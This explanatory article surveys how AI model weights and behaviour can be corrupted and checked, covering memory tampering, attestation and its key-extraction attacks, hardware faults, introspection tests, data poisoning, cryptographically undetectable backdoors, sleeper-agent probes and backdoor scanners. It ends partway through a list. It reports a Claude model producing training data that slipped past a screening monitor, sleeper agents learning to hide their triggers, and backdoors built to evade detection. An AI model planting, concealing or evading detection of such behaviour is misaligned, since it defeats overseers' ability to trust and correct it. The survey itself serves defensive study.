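In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*. Its central argument, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), is that once a model is in memory, a component with enough privileges can alter it "after the normal verification steps have completed". This applies to both the weights and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation.

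In one of Eclypsium's examples, researchers altered the model's weights and its answers changed. Lyngaas (2026) writes in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* that users could get faulty and dangerous answers to their questions as a result. Eclypsium and NVIDIA, its partner in the work, set out to show that such an attack could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it, according to Garland (2026) in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*.

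Eclypsium has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since its *ai data center security* advertises a product that compares the hardware and built-in software of AI servers with a database of more than 30 million known-good files. Still, the basic claim is hard to dispute. A signature on a file can't stop a privileged program from writing to memory later, and *GPUThor* showed that an ordinary program can sometimes gain those privileges. A demonstration can't show how often an attacker could get that far in a well-run data center.

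*Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a similar attack in the laboratory of Stealthium, another security company. A malicious Python add-on rewrote a model's weights in the graphics card's memory and corrupted the model's answers. Stealthium's sensor traces each program that starts on the card back to the code that launched it. The company is also working on a way to detect the weight changes themselves and link them to the code responsible.

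After an alarm, investigators could often use a record of the code that changed the weights to distinguish tampering from an accident. Comparing the weights with the reference copy would still be necessary, because radiation or Rowhammer can flip a bit without any program writing to the weights.

### Confidential computing

Another approach is to keep other software away from the weights. Encryption can protect a model on disk or crossing a network, but inference needs direct access to the values of the weights, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains. Confidential computing creates a protected area in the hardware where the processor can work on decrypted data. Even the operating system and server management software are not supposed to have access to it. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, confidential computing expanded from ordinary processors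 to graphics cards in 2023.

Combined with attestation, this can close much of the gap. The server starts the protected area and attests to the software inside it. That software loads the weights into the protected area, hashes them, and adds the fingerprint to the attested report. The customer compares this fingerprint with the publisher's signed one before sending any data. From then on, an attacker who controls the rest of the server shouldn't be able to change the weights.

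Code inside the protected area can still change the weights. If the malicious add-on in Stealthium's test were part of the approved software, attestation would confirm that the add-on was running as expected. Faulty hardware can also change weights inside the area. Operators would therefore still need to recheck the weights while the model runs, but they could trust the result more because outside software couldn't tamper with the checking program.

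In their 2025 paper, Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation as a future feature of their design. The feature depends on Intel's TDX Connect, which extends the protected area from the main processor to devices such as graphics cards. They also warn that attackers might modify a graphics card's built-in software to produce false measurements, or extract the attestation key by studying the chip's power use or timing.

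Physical attacks published in 2025 showed that attackers can steal such keys in practice. In one called TEE.fail, researchers placed a cheap homemade device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the data passing between them. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and also used such keys to undermine confidential computing on NVIDIA graphics cards. With a stolen key, someone running a server could falsely claim that it protects a model.

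The attack requires physical access to the server, so someone who breaks in over the internet can't carry it out. But the company that owns the server has that access, so the attack is a serious concern for customers who don't trust the company. A dishonest provider could, for example, use it to hide that it had replaced the promised model with a cheaper one.

### Checking the work without trusting the chip

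*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system for such cases that doesn't require both sides to trust the same chips. Devices on the network record what goes in and out of the servers, and the operator commits to these records in advance. Separate computers with no network connection then repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results.

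Sampling works best against changes that last. Suppose the checkers repeat 1% of the work and altered weights have produced 500 wrong outputs. The chance of missing all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If the weights were altered only long enough to produce ten wrong outputs, the chance of missing them all is about 90%.

The repeated work also has to match the original closely enough for a difference to be evidence of changed weights. Yamamoto and Matsuura's healthy model changed some of its answers just because the server processed different requests together. The checkers would have to reproduce such conditions exactly or allow for harmless differences, and any allowance could let a small change to the weights go undetected.

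## Whether activations carry enough redundancy to reveal errors

Unlike weights, activations change with every input, so the only exact reference for them is a second run of the same calculation. A check that takes less computation would have to detect errors from the activations alone, just as a parity check uses only a stored word and its parity bit.

A code makes this possible with a rule for which patterns are valid and a known minimum distance between them, as Hamming's code does.

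An ordinary network doesn't keep its valid activations more than one bit apart, because they vary almost continuously. If one input produces an activation of 0.5, a slightly different input can produce about 0.504, the next number that BF16 can store. The two bit patterns differ in a single bit, so one flip can turn a valid activation into another valid one.

There is no exact rule for validity either, so operators have to rely on examples. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded the largest activations in 27 versions of open models as they processed 5,000 texts. Across random samples of 1,000 texts, one model's maximum typically varied by about 10%. Another model's maximum rose from 7,648 to 10,240 during training, so a limit learned from an early version would have been too low for a later one.

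Even a perfect list of valid activations wouldn't be enough to catch every error, since a corrupted activation can be exactly what a different input would produce. If a fault replaces the activations for a photograph of a truck with those for a bird, the new activations are all valid, and a detector would have to check them against the photograph to find the error.

Faults in language models can have similarly plausible results. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two random bits in one weight of models that used tools to carry out tasks. In some runs, the model stayed fluent and its actions were correctly formatted, but they contained a wrong number or an unjustified change to a transaction. The team then ran wider tests on one fault that had made a model obey malicious instructions hidden in its input. The fault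 raised the success rate of such attacks from 31% to 43%, while the model's success rate on its ordinary tasks went from 56% to 58%.

### Limits learned from normal runs

The most common check on activations flags values outside the normal range. Slides for *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) give an example in which one layer's activations lie between −2 and 6 in normal runs. A fault turns a 1 into a 9, which the check detects and replaces with 0. The check would have missed a fault that turned the 1 into a 5, which is within the normal range.

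*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, an influential early range-restriction method designed mainly for image networks. Ranger runs the network on training data, records the largest value at selected points, and afterwards reduces any larger value to that limit. In six image classifiers, this cut the share of injected faults that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%, with about 0.5% more computation. In a model that steers a car, one fault moved the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91°.

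It worked less well on another steering model, where the share of harmful faults fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%. That model calculated the steering angle with a function that turns small deviations into large ones, so errors within the limits could still do damage. For language models, *FT2* protects only the most critical layers. It reduced silent data corruption by 92.92% across seven models and slowed them by 3.42% on average.

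The check achieves these large reductions even though it misses most bit flips. The table below shows why, using figures from Chen, Tian and colleagues for two models. For each model, a typical activation is rounded to a power of two, and each of its 16 bits is flipped in turn. The limit is the largest activation listed for that model.

| Model | Typical activation | Limit | Flips that exceed the limit | Largest value that passes |
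|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 32 | 696,320 | 3 of 16 | 8,192 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.25 | 167 | 1 of 16 | 1 |

The bit flips that exceed the range limit multiply the activation by at least 65,536, while those that pass multiply it by at most 256. Range limits therefore catch the few flips most likely to ruin an answer. They miss sign changes and flips that shrink a number almost to zero.

Gemma's limit is so high because a few of its activations are enormous even when nothing is wrong. A separate limit for each position in a layer could be much tighter for the other activations, but the operator would have to learn and store many more limits.

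Ranger repairs values without reporting the repairs. An operator could treat each repair as an alarm, but some repairs happen when there is no fault. With one classifier, 5 of 50,000 new images exceeded a limit without a fault, a rate of 100 false alarms per million images. That is probably far more than the number of real faults. An earlier detector that looked for unusually large values had a false alarm rate above 30%.

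Because the alarm is so uncertain, it makes sense to reduce the value to the limit, which does little harm if the value was correct. In Ranger's tests, doing this didn't reduce any model's accuracy. When the team instead set the out-of-range values in those five images to zero, the classifier got three of the images wrong.

A stricter limit catches more faults but also interferes more with healthy inputs. The team retrained the weaker model to output the steering angle in degrees and then lowered the limit to cover 99.9% of normal values instead of all of them. The share of faults that moved the steering by more than 120° fell from 2.23% to 0.27%, but the model's average error without faults rose from 2.65° to 2.88°.

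### Errors that fade without a report

Many errors never reach the output because later layers reduce or compensate for them. In inference tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, most injected faults left the model's text unchanged.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled attention layers in a language model one at a time and found that another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and could have trained it to work with parts missing.

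*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how a model compensates for disabled components in a well-studied task, completing a sentence with the right name. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, copy the name into the answer. When researchers disable the main heads that do this, a backup head takes over, and heads that normally suppress the answer do so less. Normalization, a step that rescales the activations, accounts for part of the effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers of different models, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

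Small errors can also fade without another part of the model compensating for them. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) studied the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer adds to. The researchers gradually changed the activations for one prompt into those for another. The output barely changed at first and then switched sharply, as if the activations had crossed a border between two regions. Untrained models had no such regions, and the borders became sharper with more training and in larger models. Prompts with different meanings tended to fall in different regions.

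This resembles a repairing code, in which the controller treats every pattern close to a codeword as that codeword. The closest match is Hamming's code without the eighth bit. Its 16 codewords, together with the seven patterns one flip away from each, make up all 128 possible seven-bit patterns, so the controller always finds a repair and never reports an uncorrectable error. If a network's stable regions also touch, a small error disappears, while a larger one can move the activations into a region with a different meaning, and the result looks normal in both cases.

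The evidence on where in a network errors fade is mixed. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that activations pushed off their usual path in the middle layers tended to return to it, but not those pushed off at the first or next-to-last layer. Huang and colleagues found a similar but small difference. When they flipped bits in Phi-3.5-mini's activations, its accuracy on science questions fell from 85.2% to 81.3–82.2% for faults in the first 29 blocks of layers, and to about 80.3% for faults in the last three.

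*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), by contrast, found that vectors added in late layers did not affect the output, partly because the network kept shrinking them. The results may disagree because the disturbances were of different kinds. A bit flip in a late layer can make a number enormous and distort the output directly, while a moderate added vector may need several more layers to have any effect.

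Networks also suppress some errors more than others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) disturbed activations in an early layer of six language models and measured the change near the end of the network. Some disturbances pointed in a direction that represents a concept, such as the average difference in activations between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". Others combined two such directions.

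If only the size of a disturbance mattered, a combination of two directions would have the same effect as an equally large disturbance along either one. The team describes departures from this with an exponent *p*, which would be 2 if only size mattered. For concept directions, they measured about 2.3. If the network is equally sensitive to both directions, an even combination has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large, or about 5% larger, to have the same effect. This small bias is unhelpful for detecting errors, because disturbances that resemble a real concept affect the network slightly more than mixtures of the same size.

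Error-correcting memory counts its repairs, and an operator can use the count to find a failing chip. A network that compensates for an error keeps no such record, so a corrupted weight can remain in use until the compensation fails on some input. Unusual activity in backup heads might serve as an alarm, but the compensation seems too noisy and variable to rely on.

An error's visibility is also a poor guide to how much damage it does. In *TrainSDC*, errors in the queries and keys used in attention became much smaller in later steps and barely affected the training loss at first, but they caused some of the largest lasting damage. Errors in several other places caused larger disturbances that faded. Inference doesn't update the weights, so damage can't build up in the same way, but a hidden error in attention can still change an answer.

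### Asking a model about its own activations

A language model might be able to report that something has changed its activations. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models as follows:

1. Ask the model about a word, such as "dust", and record the activations in one layer just before it answers. Subtract the average for other words to get a vector that represents "dust".
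2. Explain to the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector to the activations in the same layer while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the model gives a coherent answer, reports an injected thought and identifies it correctly, and does so before mentioning the word. Otherwise it might have noticed the word in its own text.

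Claude Opus 4.1 gave these results:

| Change to the activations | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | injected thought? | no false alarms in 100 trials |
| concept vector, best layer and strength | injected thought? | about 20% detected and identified |
| random vector, about four times as strong | injected thought? | 9 of 100 noticed |
| concept vector, best layer and strength | anything unusual? | 2 of 50 suggested real detection |

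Zero false alarms in 100 trials is a good result, although the true rate could be as high as about 3%. A 20% detection rate is low for an alarm, and it applies to concept vectors the model had been told to expect. Hardware faults are probably more like the random vectors, which were harder to notice despite being much stronger than the concept vectors.

The last row is closer to real use, where nobody warns the model about a particular fault. When asked whether anything was unusual, the model answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one, so its answer would be almost useless as an alarm.

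Opus 4 and 4.1 were the newest models in the study and performed best, so later models may do better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. The trained models also correctly identified 71.2% of concepts that hadn't appeared in their training. They are worth taking seriously as detectors of added concept vectors, but these results may not extend to bit flips, which are a very different kind of change.

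Researchers disagree about what such reports show. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models, an injection made the answer "yes" more likely regardless of its content, and that this fully explained the models' apparent success. Lindsey had checked for this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated yes-or-no questions during injections and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects instead that a model may only be noticing something odd about the trial, rather than detecting a change to its activations.

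A general signal that something is unusual could be enough for an error alarm, which doesn't require introspection. But healthy models also receive unusual inputs, and an alarm that can't tell an unusual prompt from a fault would often raise false alarms.

### The checker is part of the thing it checks

The argument for hardware-style alarms requires an independent checker, and a model reporting on itself isn't one.

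In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 often failed to detect weak injections of a concept. Sometimes it denied detecting anything even as the concept affected its answer, as when it added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". With very strong injections, the concept dominated its output or the text became garbled. The model could therefore report a disturbance only within a limited range of strengths, while a parity check detects a flipped bit equally well whether the flip changes a number by 1% or makes it enormous.

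Bit flips can also leave a model unable to answer at all. In one set of tests by Rubey and colleagues, 1.3% to 11.3% of the runs with faults, depending on the model, at some point had the model repeating a single word or symbol until it reached the length limit. An attacker who can change the weights can also make the model deny that anything is wrong.

A separate program that reads the activations would be a somewhat more independent check than asking the model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights normally denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, even though its activations showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the rate at which it reported injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with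 only 0.6% more false alarms.

A program that read this signal before the final layers wouldn't rely on the model to report it, though the faulty model would still have to produce it. Such programs are also a leading way to find backdoors in poisoned models.

### Building a code into the network

Ordinary activations don't form a code, so another option is to change the network so that they do. *Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a layer's weights so that its outputs always satisfy a known equation. The simplest version sets the last row of weights to minus the sum of the other rows, so the outputs add up to zero.

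Suppose a layer has the rows (1, 2), (3, −1) and (−4, −1). The input (2, 1) gives the outputs 4, 5 and −9, which add up to zero. These are the effects of three different errors:

| Error | Outputs | Sum | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the arithmetic gives 7 instead of 5 | 4, 7, −9 | 2 | yes |
| the weight 3 becomes 4 | 4, 7, −9 | 2 | yes |
| the input becomes (2, 3) | 8, 3, −11 | 0 | no |

The last output works like a parity bit, since it adds no information and exists only for the check. The check resembles checksummed multiplication, but the expected sum is always zero, so it can also detect changed weights. It can't detect the wrong input, because the outputs are correct for the input (2, 3). The example of the truck and the bird has the same problem, and no equation that holds for every input can solve it.

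Lu and colleagues also add 500 random equations to identify which weights changed. They corrupted up to 210 of the 5,120 weights in an image classifier's final layer, and its accuracy remained stable after the repair. But they tested only one layer in each of two small image networks. The method also treats any nonzero sum as an error, so with ordinary rounding it would need a tolerance, which would hide small faults.

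They were surprised that forcing the ten rows of the final layer to add up to zero didn't reduce accuracy. Accuracy doesn't drop because subtracting the average row from every row makes the rows add up to zero and lowers all ten scores by the same amount, so the highest score is still the highest. This should also work for the final layer of a language model, which scores every possible next word, unless the model reuses those weights to read its input, as some do.

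Some inner layers already have this kind of redundancy. Huang and colleagues report that one layer in Phi-3.5-mini turns 3,072 numbers into 16,384. The outputs therefore satisfy at least 13,312 independent equations like the one above. An operator could calculate some of these equations from the reference weights without changing the model.

These equations usually stop holding at the next nonlinear step. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so 4, 5 and −9, which sum to zero, become 4, 5 and 0, which sum to 9. In *Safe Use of Neural Networks*, Redinbo (2023) therefore uses codes only for the multiplications. Where a lookup table performs the nonlinear step, he performs the lookup twice and compares the results. A chain of such checks could cover a whole network, but each would verify only its own step.

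A network can also learn a code for its final answers. Lu and colleagues describe earlier methods in which each category has its own string of bits and the network learns to output that string. With four categories, the strings could be 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011, any two of which differ in at least three positions. An output of 00110 isn't a valid string, so the system could raise an alarm or correct it to 00111.

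This provides both a rule for what is valid and a minimum distance. But an invalid string might also come from a blurry photograph on healthy hardware, so an alarm wouldn't necessarily mean a fault. And if an error in an early layer made the network classify another object as a bird, it could output the valid string for "bird" without raising an alarm.

Hardware can calculate check bits when it writes activations to memory, which provides a true reference for checking them while they are stored. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of protection to neural networks. It assigns each value a short label for the range it falls in, and stores check bits for the labels instead of the data. If a bit flip changes 0.25 to 0.252, the label stays the same and the method ignores the error. If a flip makes the value enormous, the label no longer matches the check bits, and the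 method replaces the value with a typical one from the original range.

Graphics memory typically has 16 check bits for every 32 bytes of data. With that space, one version of RangeGuard can handle errors that change up to 64 bits, while SECDED can reliably repair only one. In simulations with Llama 3.2 1B, randomly flipping one bit in 10 billion made some runs of the unprotected model collapse. The protected model still worked well with one flip per million bits.

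The method doesn't repair errors exactly, so it suits activations better than weights, which can be restored from a reference copy. It can detect large errors and could report them. But like any memory code, it can't detect an activation that was already wrong when the hardware stored it.

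## Poisoned weights that pass every integrity check

Poisoned weights are already harmful before anyone computes a check bit or a fingerprint from them.

Suppose a developer trains a model on data that includes an attacker's examples, which plant a backdoor. The developer tests the model, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Every parity check then passes, and the running weights have the same fingerprint as the approved file. The signature is valid because the developer signed that file, and attestation confirms that the server loaded it. All of these results are correct, because the weights haven't changed since they were approved. Error-correcting memory even protects the backdoor, because it would repair a bit flip that happened to disable it.

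An inspector therefore has to look for the harmful behavior itself, usually without a clean copy of the model for comparison.

### How poisoned data gets in

Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web, where attackers can also post documents. Researchers once assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which made large models seem fairly safe. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that share would be 260 million tokens.

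In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred documents can be enough to backdoor a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

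The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the clean documents average about the same length, there are roughly 155 million of them, and a reviewer who reads 10,000 documents at random has a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Gibberish is easy to notice and does limited harm. But when the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Some backdoors may fade with further training on clean text, which slowly weakened one that switched a model from English to German.

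Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

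The same thing happened with other behaviors. These are the rates when the trigger was present:

| Behavior | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| a small image classifier reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The team's explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether German goes with Michael or with number lists. Training tends to link German to the number lists, which make up much more of each example. The clean lists rule out that link, so Michael is the remaining explanation for the German.

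A simple formula for the share of the behavior that the model learns has the same pattern:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. Training tends to keep a model as it was, and the formula represents this as imaginary counterexamples, *a* for the task alone and *c* for the trigger alone. The team used *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With *q* = 1 and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises *L* to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. The formula doesn't cover every case, since a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

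The team built the small models and datasets for the experiment, and misaligned answers increased modestly. Still, a reviewer who tested the 5,000 lists by training a model on them alone would have judged them harmless.

Reading the data for harmful content also has limits. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model wrote training data and practiced against a screening monitor. It eventually produced data that passed the monitor but made a small research model misaligned.

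### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* and prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable.

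An inspector receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and has to guess which it is. The backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than a coin flip. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

The proofs assume that certain calculations are hard, and the assumption depends on what the inspector can see:

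| The inspector can | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| only ask the model questions | any classifier | one-way functions exist |
| read the weights and training data | networks built on random Fourier features | some lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| read the weights and training data | networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | sparse PCA is hard, which follows from the hardness of the planted clique problem |

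The result is very general for an inspector who can only query the classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which can be built from one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier. If part of an input is a valid signature on the rest, the checker replaces the normal answer. Finding such an input without the key means forging a signature, so no practical amount of testing will reveal the backdoor.

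An inspector who can read the weights might notice the extra checker, since the team didn't try to hide it. Even then, the inspector couldn't find an input that triggers it.

For an inspector who sees everything, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network. A random Fourier feature network classifies an input *x* by the sign of the sum

*w*₁cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …

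The trainer picks the *g* values at random and never adjusts them, so training sets only the *w* values. A dishonest trainer picks the *g* values from a slightly different distribution that depends on the key. Adding the key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

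Distinguishing these *g* values from ordinary random numbers is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the difficulty of the same kind of problem. The ReLU version relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which is finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

The dishonest trainer in these two constructions uses clean data and runs the correct training program, but rigs the random numbers. Even a mathematical proof that the program ran as specified would pass unless it also covered the randomness. A customer could prevent the rigging by supplying the random numbers. But such proofs take considerably more work than the training itself, and they help only if the customer already knows exactly which training program to ask for.

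Unlike these networks, modern language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept and leave open whether the hidden backdoors would survive further training. The signature-based backdoors can survive it, because the team found a way to rewrite any network so that the usual training method doesn't change it.

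### What the theorem leaves open for poisoned data

The theorem applies to a trainer who controls the model or its random numbers. Someone who can only slip examples into a dataset has much less control, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think a backdoor planted this way would probably be detectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on 10,000 labeled examples makes a model react to triggers and ignore other inputs, that training has produced a working trigger detector. A defender with 10,000 such examples could run the same training and get an equally good detector. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model can't learn it from the attacker's data either.

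Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 and two secret trigger rules:

| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| the number in one position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| a weighted sum of all 16, modulo 1,024, is at least 512 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The percentages measure how well each model separated new triggers from other lists, and guessing would score 50%. With the weighted sum, the attacker's models memorized many of their training examples but never learned the rule. Three published attacks, which used sentence structure, writing style and word statistics as triggers, gave similar results for attacker and defender.

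The defender in these experiments received labeled examples of the trigger, which an operator with a suspicious model usually doesn't have. Kaneko also tried getting examples from an existing trigger-search tool. This worked well when the trigger required one or two strings to be present, took roughly three times as many examples when it required three to eight, and usually failed when it required ten. The tool also had an advantage, because it was given the exact sentence that the backdoor made the model produce.

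Kaneko's proof therefore removes the worry that cryptography could make a poisoned-data trigger impossible to reconstruct even with good examples. It doesn't provide a way to discover that a model has a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

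Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count. Suppose it gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, including 30 + 45. Instead of asking that question directly, pick a random number, such as 80:

1. Ask for 30 + 80, which gives 10.
2. Ask for 45 − 80, which gives 65.
3. Ask for 10 + 65, which gives 75, the right answer.

The random number cancels out, and the program never receives the original question. If the program's errors are spread at random, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process 101 times with different random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right result about 99% of the time.

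Using this as a defense for AI requires a task in which the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to other, random-looking questions. The team proves that the defense works when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The proof assumes only that the model has good average accuracy, which the user can test, so it also covers undetectable backdoors. But no such function is known for tasks like replying to a customer's email, and the team calls its results preliminary evidence that the idea could work for real models.

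Adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers is easier to apply. It can cancel a backdoor if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, and more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Neither method raises an alarm. A user might get correct answers from a poisoned model for years without learning that its supplier was dishonest.

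### Probes that look for planned misbehavior

Anthropic built backdoored language models to study whether safety training would remove the backdoors, and found that it didn't. *Sleeper Agents*, the paper on these models, reports that training against the bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognize their triggers better, which hid the problem.

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple detector, called a probe, could identify when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers built it from the model's activations on pairs of texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or by "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe scores each new prompt by how far its activations lie in that direction. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behavior, which was inserting security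 holes into code in some models and insulting the user in others.

The best probes had an AUROC above 99%. This means that if someone picks one prompt that sets off the backdoor and one that doesn't, the probe gives the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. It doesn't give a false alarm rate, which depends on how high a score the operator requires before raising an alarm. If the scores for both kinds of prompt followed bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of exactly 99% would allow these choices:

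| False alarm rate | Triggered prompts caught |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7% |

Anthropic's probes scored an AUROC above 99%, so they could do better than this. But a service that checks millions of prompts a day needs a very low false alarm rate, and a probe with a high AUROC may still catch little at that rate.

A more basic objection is that the backdoors were artificial. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the probes may have worked because the test models were too simple. Anthropic found that these models' activations very prominently represent whether the model is about to misbehave. This could result from training a model to switch between two very different behaviors. A model that learned to deceive people in some other way might lack such a clear signal, and an attacker who knew about the probes might train the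 signal away.

### Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

A loan model normally approves applications based on factors such as income and debt. If it approves one because of an odd pattern in the last digits, the decision may look reasonable even though the reason for it is not. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch such cases by comparing the model's internal activity when it produced an output with a record of its activity on trusted inputs. This record takes the place of the missing reference copy.

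Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues analyzed this problem as a mathematical game. The attacker chooses a function with a backdoor, and the defender has to recognize the trigger when it appears. As Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe the rules, the defender can inspect the function but has no independent source of correct answers.

The defender can win efficiently if the function comes from a class that can be learned efficiently from examples. No efficient defense exists for the much larger class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming a strong form of cryptographic scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. Kaneko points out that this obstacle applies when the attacker chooses the function directly, but not when a backdoor enters only through poisoned labels.

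Experiments on real language models show that a trigger can leave a clear trace. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights and harmless backdoors that switched their output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly. However, features that detected the trigger didn't always control the behavior, so switching them off wouldn't necessarily have disabled the backdoor.

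The researchers also knew the triggers and could look for features that responded to them. A real defender would have to decide which unusual activity matters without that help, and two other studies suggest that this is harder:

- *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a model that switches to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the activations as English in the later layers, because the trigger's signal ran separately from the model's normal representation of language. A monitor watching for signs of French there would have missed it.
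- *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) looked at backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests. Adding the trigger made the activations for a harmful request look like those for a harmless one. A detector that compares requests with normal harmless ones could therefore see nothing unusual.

These findings are compatible because a trigger can leave a strong trace in one set of features while the rest of the activity looks normal. The result depends on what the detector compares.

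### Scanning a model before use

A scanner inspects the model once, before anyone relies on it. False alarms are much easier to tolerate here than in a monitor that checks every prompt, because an engineer can investigate each flagged model by hand.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced such a scanner in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorize some of their training data, including poisoned examples, and works in three steps:

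1. Get the model to reproduce text it has memorized.
2. Look for short pieces of text that stand out and could be triggers.
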